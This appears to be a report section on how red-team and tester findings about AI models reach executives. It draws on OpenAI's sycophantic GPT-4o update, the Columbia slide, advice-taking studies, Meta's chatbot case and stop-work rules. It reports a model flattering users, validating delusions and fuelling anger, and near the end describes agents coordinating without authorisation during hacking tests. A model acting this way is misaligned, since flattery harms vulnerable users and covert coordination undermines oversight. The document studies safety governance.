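Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand. A member told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

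A model that keeps conversations going will probably also bring people back more often, so the product team could see the behaviour that worried Model Behavior as evidence of a useful product. OpenAI had some reason to be wary of heavy use. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at MIT had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more.

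OpenAI began releasing HH on April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained about its flattery almost immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

Late on Sunday, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The restored version, from late March, was itself one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman said on X had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lacked improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

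The user trial could not have done much to answer the testers' doubts. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and later concluded that this had probably made the model more agreeable. The company also used such ratings to judge the trial. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering people will look better in a trial that measures approval.

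### Whether the testers' warning was unclear or outweighed

OpenAI and the Times agree that testers had doubts but differ on how specific the doubts were. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, because some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style. It described its choice as whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". According to the Times, staff had identified sycophancy by name before the launch, and "performance metrics won out over vibes".

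If OpenAI's description is right, the testers expressed the finding poorly, and a specific report with examples might have stopped the launch. If the people who approved HH knew that Model Behavior considered it sycophantic, better writing would probably not have helped, because they would have trusted the trial results over even a clear warning.

Both accounts could be accurate. Model Behavior might have discussed sycophancy in detail on Slack and then told the people deciding on the launch only that HH felt off. OpenAI's denial covers only what testers flagged during hands-on testing, and in the same post the company wrote that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The Slack channel shows that the team had a name for the problem, but we don't know who outside the team read the channel.

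The channel and the record of the launch decision could settle this, but OpenAI has published neither. Investigators may see them. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records, including those on sycophancy.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the Times investigation, describes a clearer warning than the investigation did. It says the Model Behavior team "warned against the release" and found HH too "sycophantic". In the Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team said HH felt off and discussed sycophancy, but not that it asked anyone to stop the launch. If it never did, the executives received a worrying impression but no request to act on it.

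The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the people who had tried the model. His criticism is fair in this case, but testers' impressions can also be false alarms, so a lab would do better to treat "felt off" as a reason to run a specific test before launch.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI agreed to let behavioural problems block a launch, and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and to publish known limitations even for small updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests and decided to speed up that work. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

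GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than earlier models and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

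A better model doesn't show that testers' impressions now count for more in launch decisions. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that behavioural problems can now block a launch, but it followed failed tests. We still don't know whether testers' worries could delay a launch if no test had measured the problem.

The commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

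### The last line of the Columbia slide

Engineers can also put a precise warning in writing and still leave readers unaware of it. When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team tried to work out how serious the damage was. They estimated it with Crater, a model based on tests with much smaller pieces of debris.

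Boeing's engineers prepared slides for the team's briefing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reproduced one in its report, with notes by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A busy manager could easily take that to mean that the damage estimate erred on the side of caution. Tufte pointed out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not the predicted damage.

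On the last line, the engineers estimated the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The piece that hit Columbia was 640 times larger by that estimate, and about 400 times larger according to later analysis. This difference was a strong reason to distrust the reassuring title, which Tufte suggested replacing with "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

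Tufte also criticised the slide's layout and wording. The engineers spread 11 simple sentences over six levels of headings and bullet points, and used "significant" or "significantly" five times with very different meanings. The board agreed that a senior manager could read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives. It had received similar slides from NASA officials in place of technical reports, and considered this a sign of poor technical communication at NASA. Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, welcomed the board's criticism and wrote that serious analysis requires serious tools.

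Shortening the briefing removed still more information. The engineers had already cut it to fit the schedule before presenting it for 40 minutes to the Mission Evaluation Room, the group of engineers supporting the flight. The managers in charge of the mission then gave the subject three minutes, and their leader hurried towards the conclusion that the flight was in no danger. Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, killing all seven people aboard.

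Some critics thought Tufte made too much of the slide. Design Observer (2003) objected that he was blaming a shuttle accident on bad information design, as he had after Challenger. *Five Experts Dispute Edward Tufte on PowerPoint* makes the more general criticism that he judges slides as if the speaker would say nothing while showing them. The engineers did have 40 minutes to explain theirs, but the slides also circulated as email attachments, and anyone who read them that way had only the text.

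The engineers' analysis was poor, which is a better reason to doubt that a clearer slide would have saved the crew. The board found that Boeing's Houston engineers had misinterpreted Crater and had not consulted more experienced colleagues in California, so they might have written a clear slide with the wrong conclusion. Shuttle managers had also refused the team's request for pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence they needed. The board therefore recommended changes in who held authority over safety.

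Still, the slide contains a mistake that a red team could easily repeat. Suppose testers title a report "Agent passes safety evaluation" and mention at the end that no test lasted longer than ten minutes, although customers will run the agent for ten hours. That 60-fold difference belongs in the title or the first sentence. If someone has to cut a 40-minute briefing to three minutes, the testers should choose what stays.

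### Turning "felt off" into a finding

Imagine that Model Behavior had taken its impression of HH and tested one part of it before the launch. With invented results, the testers might have sent the executives this:

> The new model supports users' false beliefs more than three times as often as the current one, and we recommend delaying Thursday's launch by five working days. We gave both models the same 200 prompts, in which a user states a false belief and asks for support. The current model endorsed the belief 18 times (9%) and the new one 62 times (31%), a rise of 22 percentage points (95% interval about 14 to 30). Two reviewers judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. In one case, a user had stopped taking prescribed medicine because they believed they were cured. The new model congratulated them, while the current one urged them to call their doctor. We attach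 three transcripts chosen at random from the 62 failures, and the worst one. We are most worried about people who are unwell or losing touch with reality, because the model may strengthen a dangerous belief. The good ratings in the user trial don't settle this, since people often like being agreed with. We don't know how often users write such prompts, whether the problem grows in long conversations or what caused it. We ask you to decide by noon on Tuesday whether to delay the launch while we look for a fix, and to record why if you go ahead.

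An executive who reads only the first two sentences still learns the result and what the testers want. Without the comparison to the current model, 31% would be hard to interpret. If the current model also scored 31%, launching the new one wouldn't make this problem worse, although the lab should still fix it.

The 95% interval indicates how far chance in the choice of prompts could have affected the result. The standard formula for the difference between two proportions gives

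0.22 ± 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91/200 + 0.31 × 0.69/200),

or about 14 to 30 percentage points. Because both models answered the same prompts, the testers could do better with a calculation that uses the paired answers. If both models failed on 12 of the prompts, the interval would narrow to about 15 to 29 points. Either way, chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole rise.

But the interval can't show whether the prompts resemble what users write. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with the model, and one in 1,000 includes such a prompt. A rise of 22 points would then mean that the model endorses false beliefs 22,000 more times a day. If only one conversation in 10,000 includes such a prompt, the figure is 2,200. The guess about how common these prompts are affects the estimate much more than the sampling error does, so testers who include an estimate of total harm should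 state that guess.

Randomly chosen transcripts show a typical failure, and the worst transcript shows how serious a failure can be. An executive who sees only the worst one may suspect, partly correctly, that the testers went looking for it. Stating how the testers chose each transcript answers that suspicion in advance.

Such a test is fairly quick. The two models produce 400 answers, which a reviewer spending a minute on each can judge in just under seven hours. Writing good prompts might take another day or two. A team with only an hour can still describe three prompts, what each model answered, why the difference worries them and what test would check it. This would give much more to act on than "felt off" to an executive, who could still ask for the full test before deciding.

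### What the written finding leaves out

The 200 prompts measure only one kind of sycophancy, the endorsement of false beliefs. OpenAI's update also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which the prompts could miss. If engineers train the model until it passes, it may stop endorsing false beliefs but flatter users just as much in other ways. The testers should therefore keep their first impression in the report, in their own words, and try the model by hand again after any fix.

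Testers may also have noticed things they can't yet explain, such as an odd eagerness in how the model ends its answers. OpenAI described its hands-on testing as partly a matter of "judgment and taste", which a percentage doesn't convey very well. Szulanski noted that passing on tacit knowledge may take many separate exchanges. A 20-minute call with the tester who first felt uneasy might tell the executive more than three extra pages would.

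A live demonstration is better than a written report when the harm develops gradually or depends on tone. One flattering answer can look harmless in a transcript, but 40 exchanges of the model agreeing with everything may unsettle an executive. It would help to show the old and new models side by side and let the executive suggest some of the prompts, so they can see the testers haven't picked only prompts that produce the failure. A written report is more reliable for showing how often a failure happens.

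A demonstration can also help when an executive and a tester disagree about what "warm" or "flattering" means, since both can point to the same answer.

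## Choosing who delivers the finding and how the executive is asked to judge it

An executive can read a clear report, repeat it accurately in a meeting and still barely change their mind. People usually trust their own judgement more than someone else's, even when the other person knows more. A lab can't remove that tendency, but it can choose who delivers a finding and when the executive has to estimate the danger as a number.

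### How far a finding moves an executive

Psychologists measure how much a person listens with the weight of advice. This is how far the person moves from their first estimate towards an adviser's, as a share of the gap between the two:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people factual questions, such as the dates of historical events, then showed them someone else's answers and let them revise their own. They measured the weight each person gave the advice, from 0 if the person ignored it to 1 if they adopted it completely. Participants gave their own opinions more weight than the advice. They also formed opinions of an adviser quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

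Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive will delay a launch if they think the chance of serious harm is above 10%. They start at 2%, and the red team says 20%. If the executive gives the red team's estimate a weight of 0.3, they end at 2 + 0.3 × (20 − 2) = 7.4% and launch. With a weight of 0.5, they end at 11% and delay. The decision changes at a weight of about 0.44.

The executive who launches has nearly quadrupled their estimate in response to the finding, and may sincerely feel that they took the testers very seriously. Their starting point also matters, because an executive who began at 6% would reach 10.2% with the same weight of 0.3.

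The experiments mostly used quantities such as dates and prices, and people may adjust small probabilities differently. An executive who thinks in multiples might regard 6.3% as halfway between 2% and 20%, since it is about three times 2% and about a third of 20%. They could then move what they consider halfway toward the testers' estimate and still launch.

When two people know about equally much, averaging their estimates is usually the best strategy, although people do it only some of the time, according to *Seeking advice*. A red team that has spent weeks with a model should know more about it than the executive does, which is a reason to give the team's estimate more than half the weight. But *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out, in defence of people who discount advice, that trusting others too much outside the laboratory can have serious consequences. Testers can overrate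 their own attacks, and an executive who has sat through several false alarms has a reason to move less than halfway towards their estimate. If an executive gives a finding little weight, people should therefore ask for the executive's reasons before calling it arrogance.

Testers who expect the executive to discount their estimate may be tempted to inflate it. At a weight of 0.3, the red team would have to claim nearly 29% to get its delay. That might work once, but if the executive found out, the team could struggle to restore its reputation.

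### Whether powerful people listen less

Executives might discount advice more than other people do because they are used to being in charge. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies that tested this. In one, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power, some about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. Everyone then saw estimates presented as another person's, which were actually the correct answers to the nearest dollar.

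People who had recalled having power gave advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had recalled lacking it and 0.26 for the control group. The difference between the high-power and low-power groups accounted for about 5% of the variation in weights that other measured factors didn't explain (a partial eta squared of 0.05). The high-power group was also more confident in its first answers, though those answers were no more accurate.

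Another of the studies used real advice of varying quality about university tuition fees. The high-power group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average and the low-power group's by $8,748, but a gap that large could easily be due to chance. The researchers also surveyed the colleagues of 208 people who were about to start a business degree. The colleagues rated people who reported having more power at work as slightly less likely to take advice. They also tended to rate people who took advice as better leaders, which may reassure an executive who fears that giving way to a tester looks weak.

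*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reported much larger effects. In one of its four experiments, 132 students estimated the money in jars of coins. Those who had recalled having power gave advice an average weight of 0.14, compared with 0.63 for those who had recalled lacking it. Partial eta squared for power ranged from 0.17 to 0.35 across the first three experiments. In the third, some participants learned that their adviser had been among the top 5% of performers. People who had recalled lacking power completely ignored this expert in 7% of their judgements. Those who had recalled having power did so in 56%, about as often as they ignored an average performer.

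The two papers have different implications for the executive who starts at 2% and hears 20%:

| Group in the experiment | Weight of advice | Executive's final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| High power, See and colleagues | 0.19 | 5.4% |
| Low power, See and colleagues | 0.28 | 7.0% |
| High power, Tost and colleagues | 0.14 | 4.5% |
| Low power, Tost and colleagues | 0.63 | 13.3% |

How powerful people feel makes little difference to the decision with the smaller figures, because even those who feel powerless discount the finding enough to launch. Whether they launch with the larger figures depends only on how powerful they feel.

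The smaller figures are safer to rely on. Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, in May 2025 after an investigation into alleged research misconduct (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). Gino denies any misconduct (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025). That paper is not among the four that the blog Data Colada challenged in 2023. But Many Co-Authors, a website that collects co-authors' accounts of where the data in Gino's papers came from, lists her as involved in collecting data for all four of the 2012 paper's experiments. The site's organisers have not vetted those accounts.

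Both papers' experiments made people feel powerful by having them write about power for a few minutes. A chief executive has held power for years, among staff who want promotions, so the effect on the executive could be larger or smaller.

The last experiment in the 2012 paper suggests a remedy, though its data are open to the same doubt. All 202 participants first recalled having power. Those who expected to compete with an expert adviser later ignored the expert in 39% of their judgements, while those who expected to cooperate did so in 15%. *Trust is a two-way street* similarly suggests that advisers are more persuasive when they show trust in the person they advise. A lab could act on both suggestions with little effort by telling the executive and the red team beforehand that they will plan the fix together. They would then be working on the same problem as colleagues, and the executive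 would have less to gain from proving the red team wrong.

### Whether managers reject what outsiders tell them

The best-known research on "not invented here" syndrome did not measure the attitude engineers use the term for. It therefore doesn't show that executives will dismiss an outside evaluator who doesn't know the product, though a lab might expect them to.

Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, studied 50 project groups at a large American company's research laboratory. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, staff listed everyone they had talked to about work. Managers rated each group's performance from 1 to 7. Groups whose members had been on the project for an average of 1.5 to 5 years scored between 4.8 and 4.9, while groups averaging 5 years or more scored 4.1. Among groups averaging at least 2.5 years, those whose members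 had been there longer talked less to professionals outside the company.

The published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the weaker performance mainly to a decline in communication among group members and with important outside sources. *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (Katz, 1980) found that stable groups also became cut off from information elsewhere in their own organisation. The engineers may simply have heard fewer good ideas from outside, and neither paper shows that they rejected the ones they heard. The research also compared different groups instead of following the same ones as they aged.

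*Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (Menon and Pfeffer, 2003) describes managers who preferred outsiders' knowledge to their own colleagues'. Fresh Choice, an American salad restaurant chain, admired a small competitor called Zoopa and copied its restaurant design and staff training. It bought Zoopa in 1997, partly to acquire its ideas. Once the Zoopa managers were colleagues, Fresh Choice's executives lost interest in what they knew and criticised their food costs and waste. All three Zoopa general managers who had joined the company left within three months.

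At Xerox the order was reversed. In the mid-1990s, scientists at its Palo Alto research centre began work on a web service for printing, summarising and translating documents. One Xerox executive called it an "ugly baby", and by 1999 the company had stopped funding it. When an outside firm, Impresse, developed a similar service, Xerox sent two managers to consider a partnership or even a purchase.

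Menon and Pfeffer suggest two reasons why managers prefer outsiders' ideas to those of colleagues. A manager who praises a colleague's idea helps a rival for promotion, and managers see a colleague's mistakes close up but only an outsider's finished product. They also asked 110 business students to divide credit between two hotel managers who had achieved similar results. The students gave an average bonus of $57 to the manager who had copied a service from a competitor and $42 to the one who had copied a service from within the same chain.

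Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006) reported in *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* that people expected to lose more status by using an internal rival's knowledge than an external rival's. The effect weakened when people first affirmed their own worth. A Chicago Booth Review article of the same title points out that preferring external knowledge can be expensive when a company already has the same knowledge.

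The two lines of research are compatible, since managers can talk to outsiders too little and still be impressed when they do. This suggests that a lab's internal red team may face more scepticism than an outside evaluator with the same result. The executive may compete with the red team's head for staff and computing power. The executive has also seen the team's broken scripts and its arguments about scoring, whereas an outside evaluator's errors are just as likely but harder to see.

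The comparison is limited because Fresh Choice and Xerox wanted ideas that would help them make money, whereas acting on a safety finding usually means giving some up. An executive may welcome an outsider's advice on how to sell more but be much less glad to hear that a launch should be delayed. Menon and Pfeffer also called their research exploratory, and we can't tell from two companies how common the preference is.

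Katz and Allen's results suggest that a red team, too, may stop hearing about new methods of attack after six years together. A lab could rotate one or two members a year without breaking up the team, since the groups in that study did best with moderate turnover.

### How bad news softens on the way up

Someone has to pass a finding on before an executive can discount it, and people dislike passing on bad news. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated this in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). Students took a telephone message asking another participant to ring home about either good or bad news. They passed on good news more readily and more fully. When the news was bad, they more often told him only to ring home. These students had not caused the bad news and had no reason to fear the person receiving it. A line manager whose bonus depends on the launch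 has much more reason to leave something out.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson examined the beliefs behind such silence in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), using interviews at a large technology company and surveys of other workers. They identified five beliefs that people often hold without having tested them:

- A boss who helped to create a project will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
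- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will damage your career.

The first two beliefs discourage a tester, even before the meeting, from raising a half-explained result about a launch that the executive planned. The second belief may also have kept OpenAI's testers from saying more than that the GPT-4o update "felt" off, since they had no sycophancy test to cite. Legal protection for staff who speak up may reduce the fear of punishment, but it doesn't give testers the data they think they need.

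Softening and discounting make each other worse. Suppose two managers each reduce the red team's estimate by a quarter, perhaps because they think the testers overreact a little. The estimate falls from 20% to 15% and then to about 11%. An executive who started at 2% and gives the estimate a weight of 0.3 now ends at 4.8%. To reach the 10% limit, the executive would need to give it a weight of about 0.86 instead of 0.44.

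The managers may be right that the testers exaggerate, so a lab should let managers comment on a finding but not edit it. The testers' own sentence and number can go to the executive unchanged, with the manager's signed comment beside them. The testers should also get a copy of what the executive received. If a lab sends every serious finding this way, a tester who reports one isn't bypassing their manager.

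### Choosing the messenger

A lab has four realistic choices, and can combine them.

| Who delivers the finding | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The testers | They can answer questions about what they saw | The executive may see them as rivals or habitual alarmists |
| Their line manager | The manager knows the executive and the schedule | The manager may soften the finding and can't answer detailed questions |
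| An outside evaluator | The evaluator doesn't compete for promotion | The lab controls what the evaluator can see, and the report may arrive late |
| Two independent teams | Agreement makes a mistake by one team less likely | Testing takes about twice the staff time, and shared tools can produce shared errors |

The testers should normally deliver the finding themselves, with their manager present to discuss what a delay would involve. This takes perhaps an hour of one tester's time and removes the step where the finding is most likely to be softened, although testers may still defer to the executive.

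An outside evaluator is worth the extra time and money when the executive doubts the red team's competence or motives. Asking the executive "Whose result would you believe?" before the test is a quick way to find out, and makes it harder for them to reject the evaluator later. The evaluator must have enough access to reach a different conclusion from the red team's. Spending three days checking the team's spreadsheet would add very little evidence, even if the evaluator is well respected and puts their name to the result.

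Adding a second team may persuade an executive less than expected. Yaniv (2012) notes that people give others' opinions roughly the same total weight whether they hear two, four or eight of them. If an executive gives all advice a combined weight of 0.3, a second team that also says 20% leaves the executive's estimate at 7.4%, where the first team left it. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (2007) similarly concludes that people gain substantially from several opinions, but less than they could, because they favour their own.

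A second team is useful mostly for catching the first team's mistakes. It should choose its own methods and record its estimate before it sees the other result. If the two estimates agree, someone should ask the executive to explain in writing why both are wrong, which is harder than quietly settling on a low number. Few findings justify the expense of a second team, but one that could delay a flagship model for a month probably does.

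### When to ask for a written estimate

If an executive writes down their estimate of the chance of serious harm before and after a briefing, the lab can see whether the briefing changed their mind. Without the first estimate, the lab can't tell whether an executive who says 7% afterwards has changed their view a lot or not at all.

But asking for the first number can make it harder to change. See and colleagues note that people discount advice most when they have already formed a judgement. In a 1955 study by the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, participants judged the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own answers gave in to the group less often than those who had written nothing. Committing to an answer helped them because the group was wrong, but an executive who has committed to 2% may resist a red team that is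 right.

Asking for an estimate before the briefing therefore makes sense only when the executive already has a view. An executive who has promised customers a date, told colleagues that the model is safe, or helped to plan the launch has a position whether or not they write it down, and recording it lets the testers address it directly.

An executive who is new to the question should see the evidence, then write down an estimate before hearing the red team's number. That way, their first estimate takes the evidence into account. In the earlier example, starting at 6% instead of 2% was enough to change the decision.

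A first estimate is easier to abandon if the executive gives a range, such as 1% to 8%, names a result that would move them above it, and sends it privately to a safety reviewer who doesn't report to them. Nobody should read it out in a meeting. After the briefing, the question on the form should be "What is your estimate now, and why?", so that changing it seems like part of the job, rather than "Do you stand by your estimate?", which would invite them to defend it.

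If an executive starts at 9%, hears 10% and ends at 11%, the formula gives a weight of 2, even though everyone nearly agrees. See and colleagues counted any weight above 1 as 1, but a lab would do better to calculate weights only when the executive's starting estimate is far from the one they hear. The lab also shouldn't reward executives for high weights, because the testers are sometimes wrong.

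An executive who knows that 10% triggers a delay also has a reason to write 9%. The lab can avoid this by basing the default decision on the average of the executive's first estimate and the testers' estimate. In the example, the average is 11%, so the launch waits unless someone overrules the result and explains why. Averaging gives the testers a reason to exaggerate and the executive a reason to start low. Serious harm is too rare to show who was right, but a lab can score both on smaller predictions, such as whether outside attackers will break a safeguard within a month.

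If the executive's second estimate is 15% and they launch anyway, a more persuasive messenger is unlikely to change the next decision.

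## Giving someone the power to stop, and staff a way past a refusal

If an executive estimates that the chance of serious harm exceeds the lab's own limit and launches anyway, they have understood the finding but think something else outweighs it. A clearer report won't change that. But someone else can hold the power to stop the work, and staff can have somewhere else to take their concerns if the executive rejects them.

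### Going ahead with the danger in view

Executives at the leading labs say openly what they weigh against the danger. *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, The New Voice of Ukraine's account of an Axios report from November 2026, draws on more than 20 interviews about OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers and executives at both companies disagreed about how fast to develop AI and whether people could be sure of controlling it. The executives justify their investment by pointing to medical breakthroughs and faster science, and they warn that China could overtake American companies if the United States held back. They can make both arguments without disputing anything a tester has found.

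Experts disagree among themselves too. Some are convinced that people can control much more capable systems, while others want to pause the training of new models now. So an executive who wants to go ahead can usually find an expert who agrees.

Anthropic's history suggests that whoever runs an AI lab will face commercial pressure. Its seven founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders put commercial growth ahead of safety. Five years after they started the company, some of Anthropic's staff make much the same complaint about them.

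Worries about competition are especially hard to counter with a safety finding, because testing one lab's model doesn't show what other labs will do. Suppose an executive accepts the red team's estimate that a launch carries a 10% chance of serious harm, but expects a rival to release a similar model within weeks. They think the chance would still be 8% if they waited, so a delay would reduce it by only 2 percentage points and lose the lab its lead. The red team could present much stronger evidence for its 10% estimate without changing the executive's 8%. If executives at three labs all reason this way, none of them will delay, even if all three would prefer that everyone did.

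A lab can at least make this argument explicit by asking the executive to write down both numbers. Someone who writes "10% if we launch, 8% if we wait" is predicting what a rival will do, and colleagues can later check whether the rival launched.

### What Meta's staff asked for and what Zuckerberg decided

Internal messages from Meta record a disagreement of this kind. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms and obtained the messages through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages that became public in January 2026.

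Meta released its AI companions, chatbots that play a character, in early 2024. That January, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic companions who were under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to block such characters because they sexualise minors. Other employees wanted controls that let parents turn the chatbots off. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions.

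The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. The messages only partly support this. According to a February 2024 message, Mark Zuckerberg thought the companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with underage characters. He therefore seems to have agreed with Sinha and Davis about underage characters.

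But a summary of a meeting on February 20 records that Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to explain its approach as a matter of choice and non-censorship. In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls and that staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use. One added that the managers in charge of generative AI had cited his decision to resist the controls.

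Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking. He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit companions away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage companions for romance. His account of the February message is fair, but it doesn't address the parental controls.

Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents the state cited, so every description of his views in them is someone else's summary. A manager who wants to win an argument has a reason to say the boss has already decided. A short decision note from Zuckerberg would have removed the doubt about what he had decided.

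If the summaries are accurate, better communication would not have helped, because he knew the proposal well enough to ask for something looser. He may have sincerely believed in choice, which would explain permissive rules for adults quite well but would be an odd reason to deny parents an off switch.

Meta changed course after outsiders learned what it was doing. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the company's guidelines allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta replied that the document was in error and that it was changing its policies. In January 2026, two years after Sinha's message, it suspended teenagers' access to the companions until it had built a new version.

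### Where the New Mexico case stands

The trial began in February 2026. In March a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the rest of the case without a jury. On August 6 he ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026).

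Biedscheid's orders, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), require Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using them to simulate such interactions with a minor. He wrote that Meta had "expressed exasperated surprise" that young people weren't using the chatbots as intended, when it should have expected misuse. This reasoning about what Meta could foresee doesn't depend on whether Zuckerberg overruled anyone, so the claim that he did remains an allegation.

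Meta has said it will appeal, which Torrez expects to take "months, if not years", according to Source NM. The new safeguards apply only in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing them. Its obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

Two other cases are easy to confuse with this one. New Mexico is not part of the $17 billion settlement described in Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs for $17B*. The $25 billion penalty the state won in October concerns misleading statements about users' data (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*).

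The judgment contains a protection that labs' own policies lack. During the five years, Meta can't weaken the court's minimum safeguards without the state's written agreement or a court order, and it has to report on its compliance every six months. But the order came 31 months after Sinha's warning, and a lab may release several generations of a model in that time.

### Advising, approving and stopping at once

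A company can check an executive in roughly three ways. It can have a safety body advise the executive, give that body a veto, or give the staff on duty the power to stop the work themselves.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can bring together evidence from several teams and takes little time, but it can only advise. Executives who disagree with it can still go ahead, just as they could after hearing from a single tester. It mainly makes their refusal to follow its advice more visible, if someone writes the recommendation down and keeps it.

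A veto makes the work wait until a particular person or body agrees. Under OpenAI's draft rules for large training runs, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each block a run. The executive then has to persuade the safety side that the work can go ahead. The burden of proof was reversed on the night before Challenger's launch, when Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the launch would fail.

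Responders who can stop work at once are useful when danger develops in minutes. In Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. The worker doesn't have to prove that the fault is serious, and most pulls don't stop the line.

Who should be able to stop work depends mainly on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. Halting a test run wastes some hours of computing, so a junior responder can reasonably have that power. Delaying a flagship launch may cost millions of dollars, so that decision should need someone senior. Restarting should need more authority than stopping, because whoever restarts the work is claiming that the danger has gone. OpenAI wrongly assumed the danger had gone when it resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

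### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

The incident response section of OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident mixes rules already in use with plans. The table separates the two as of August 26, 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Paging staff at any hour for the most severe alerts | In force |
| Letting the staff who answer the page end the experiment | In force |
| Pausing if the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force, as an expectation |
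| Monitoring agents' written reasoning wherever a model can use tools | Partly in force, and expanding |
| Shutting down a test automatically if nobody answers the page | Under construction |
| Halting tests across the whole company by type of model or task | Under construction |
| Severity levels that determine what staff must escalate and how they respond | Promised |
| Clear decision rights over pausing, isolating systems and approving a restart | Promised |

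The 30-minute rule is the most important change, because uncertainty alone should now lead to a pause. But its effect depends on what counts as a false alert. The port-sweep alert of June 27 was accurate, yet a responder today could still attribute it to the hacking test and close it as harmless within five minutes. The promised severity levels should help, because OpenAI intends them to cover unauthorised coordination between agents. The June responders had found such coordination, and under a rule like this they would have had to pass it on whatever they thought of the port sweep.

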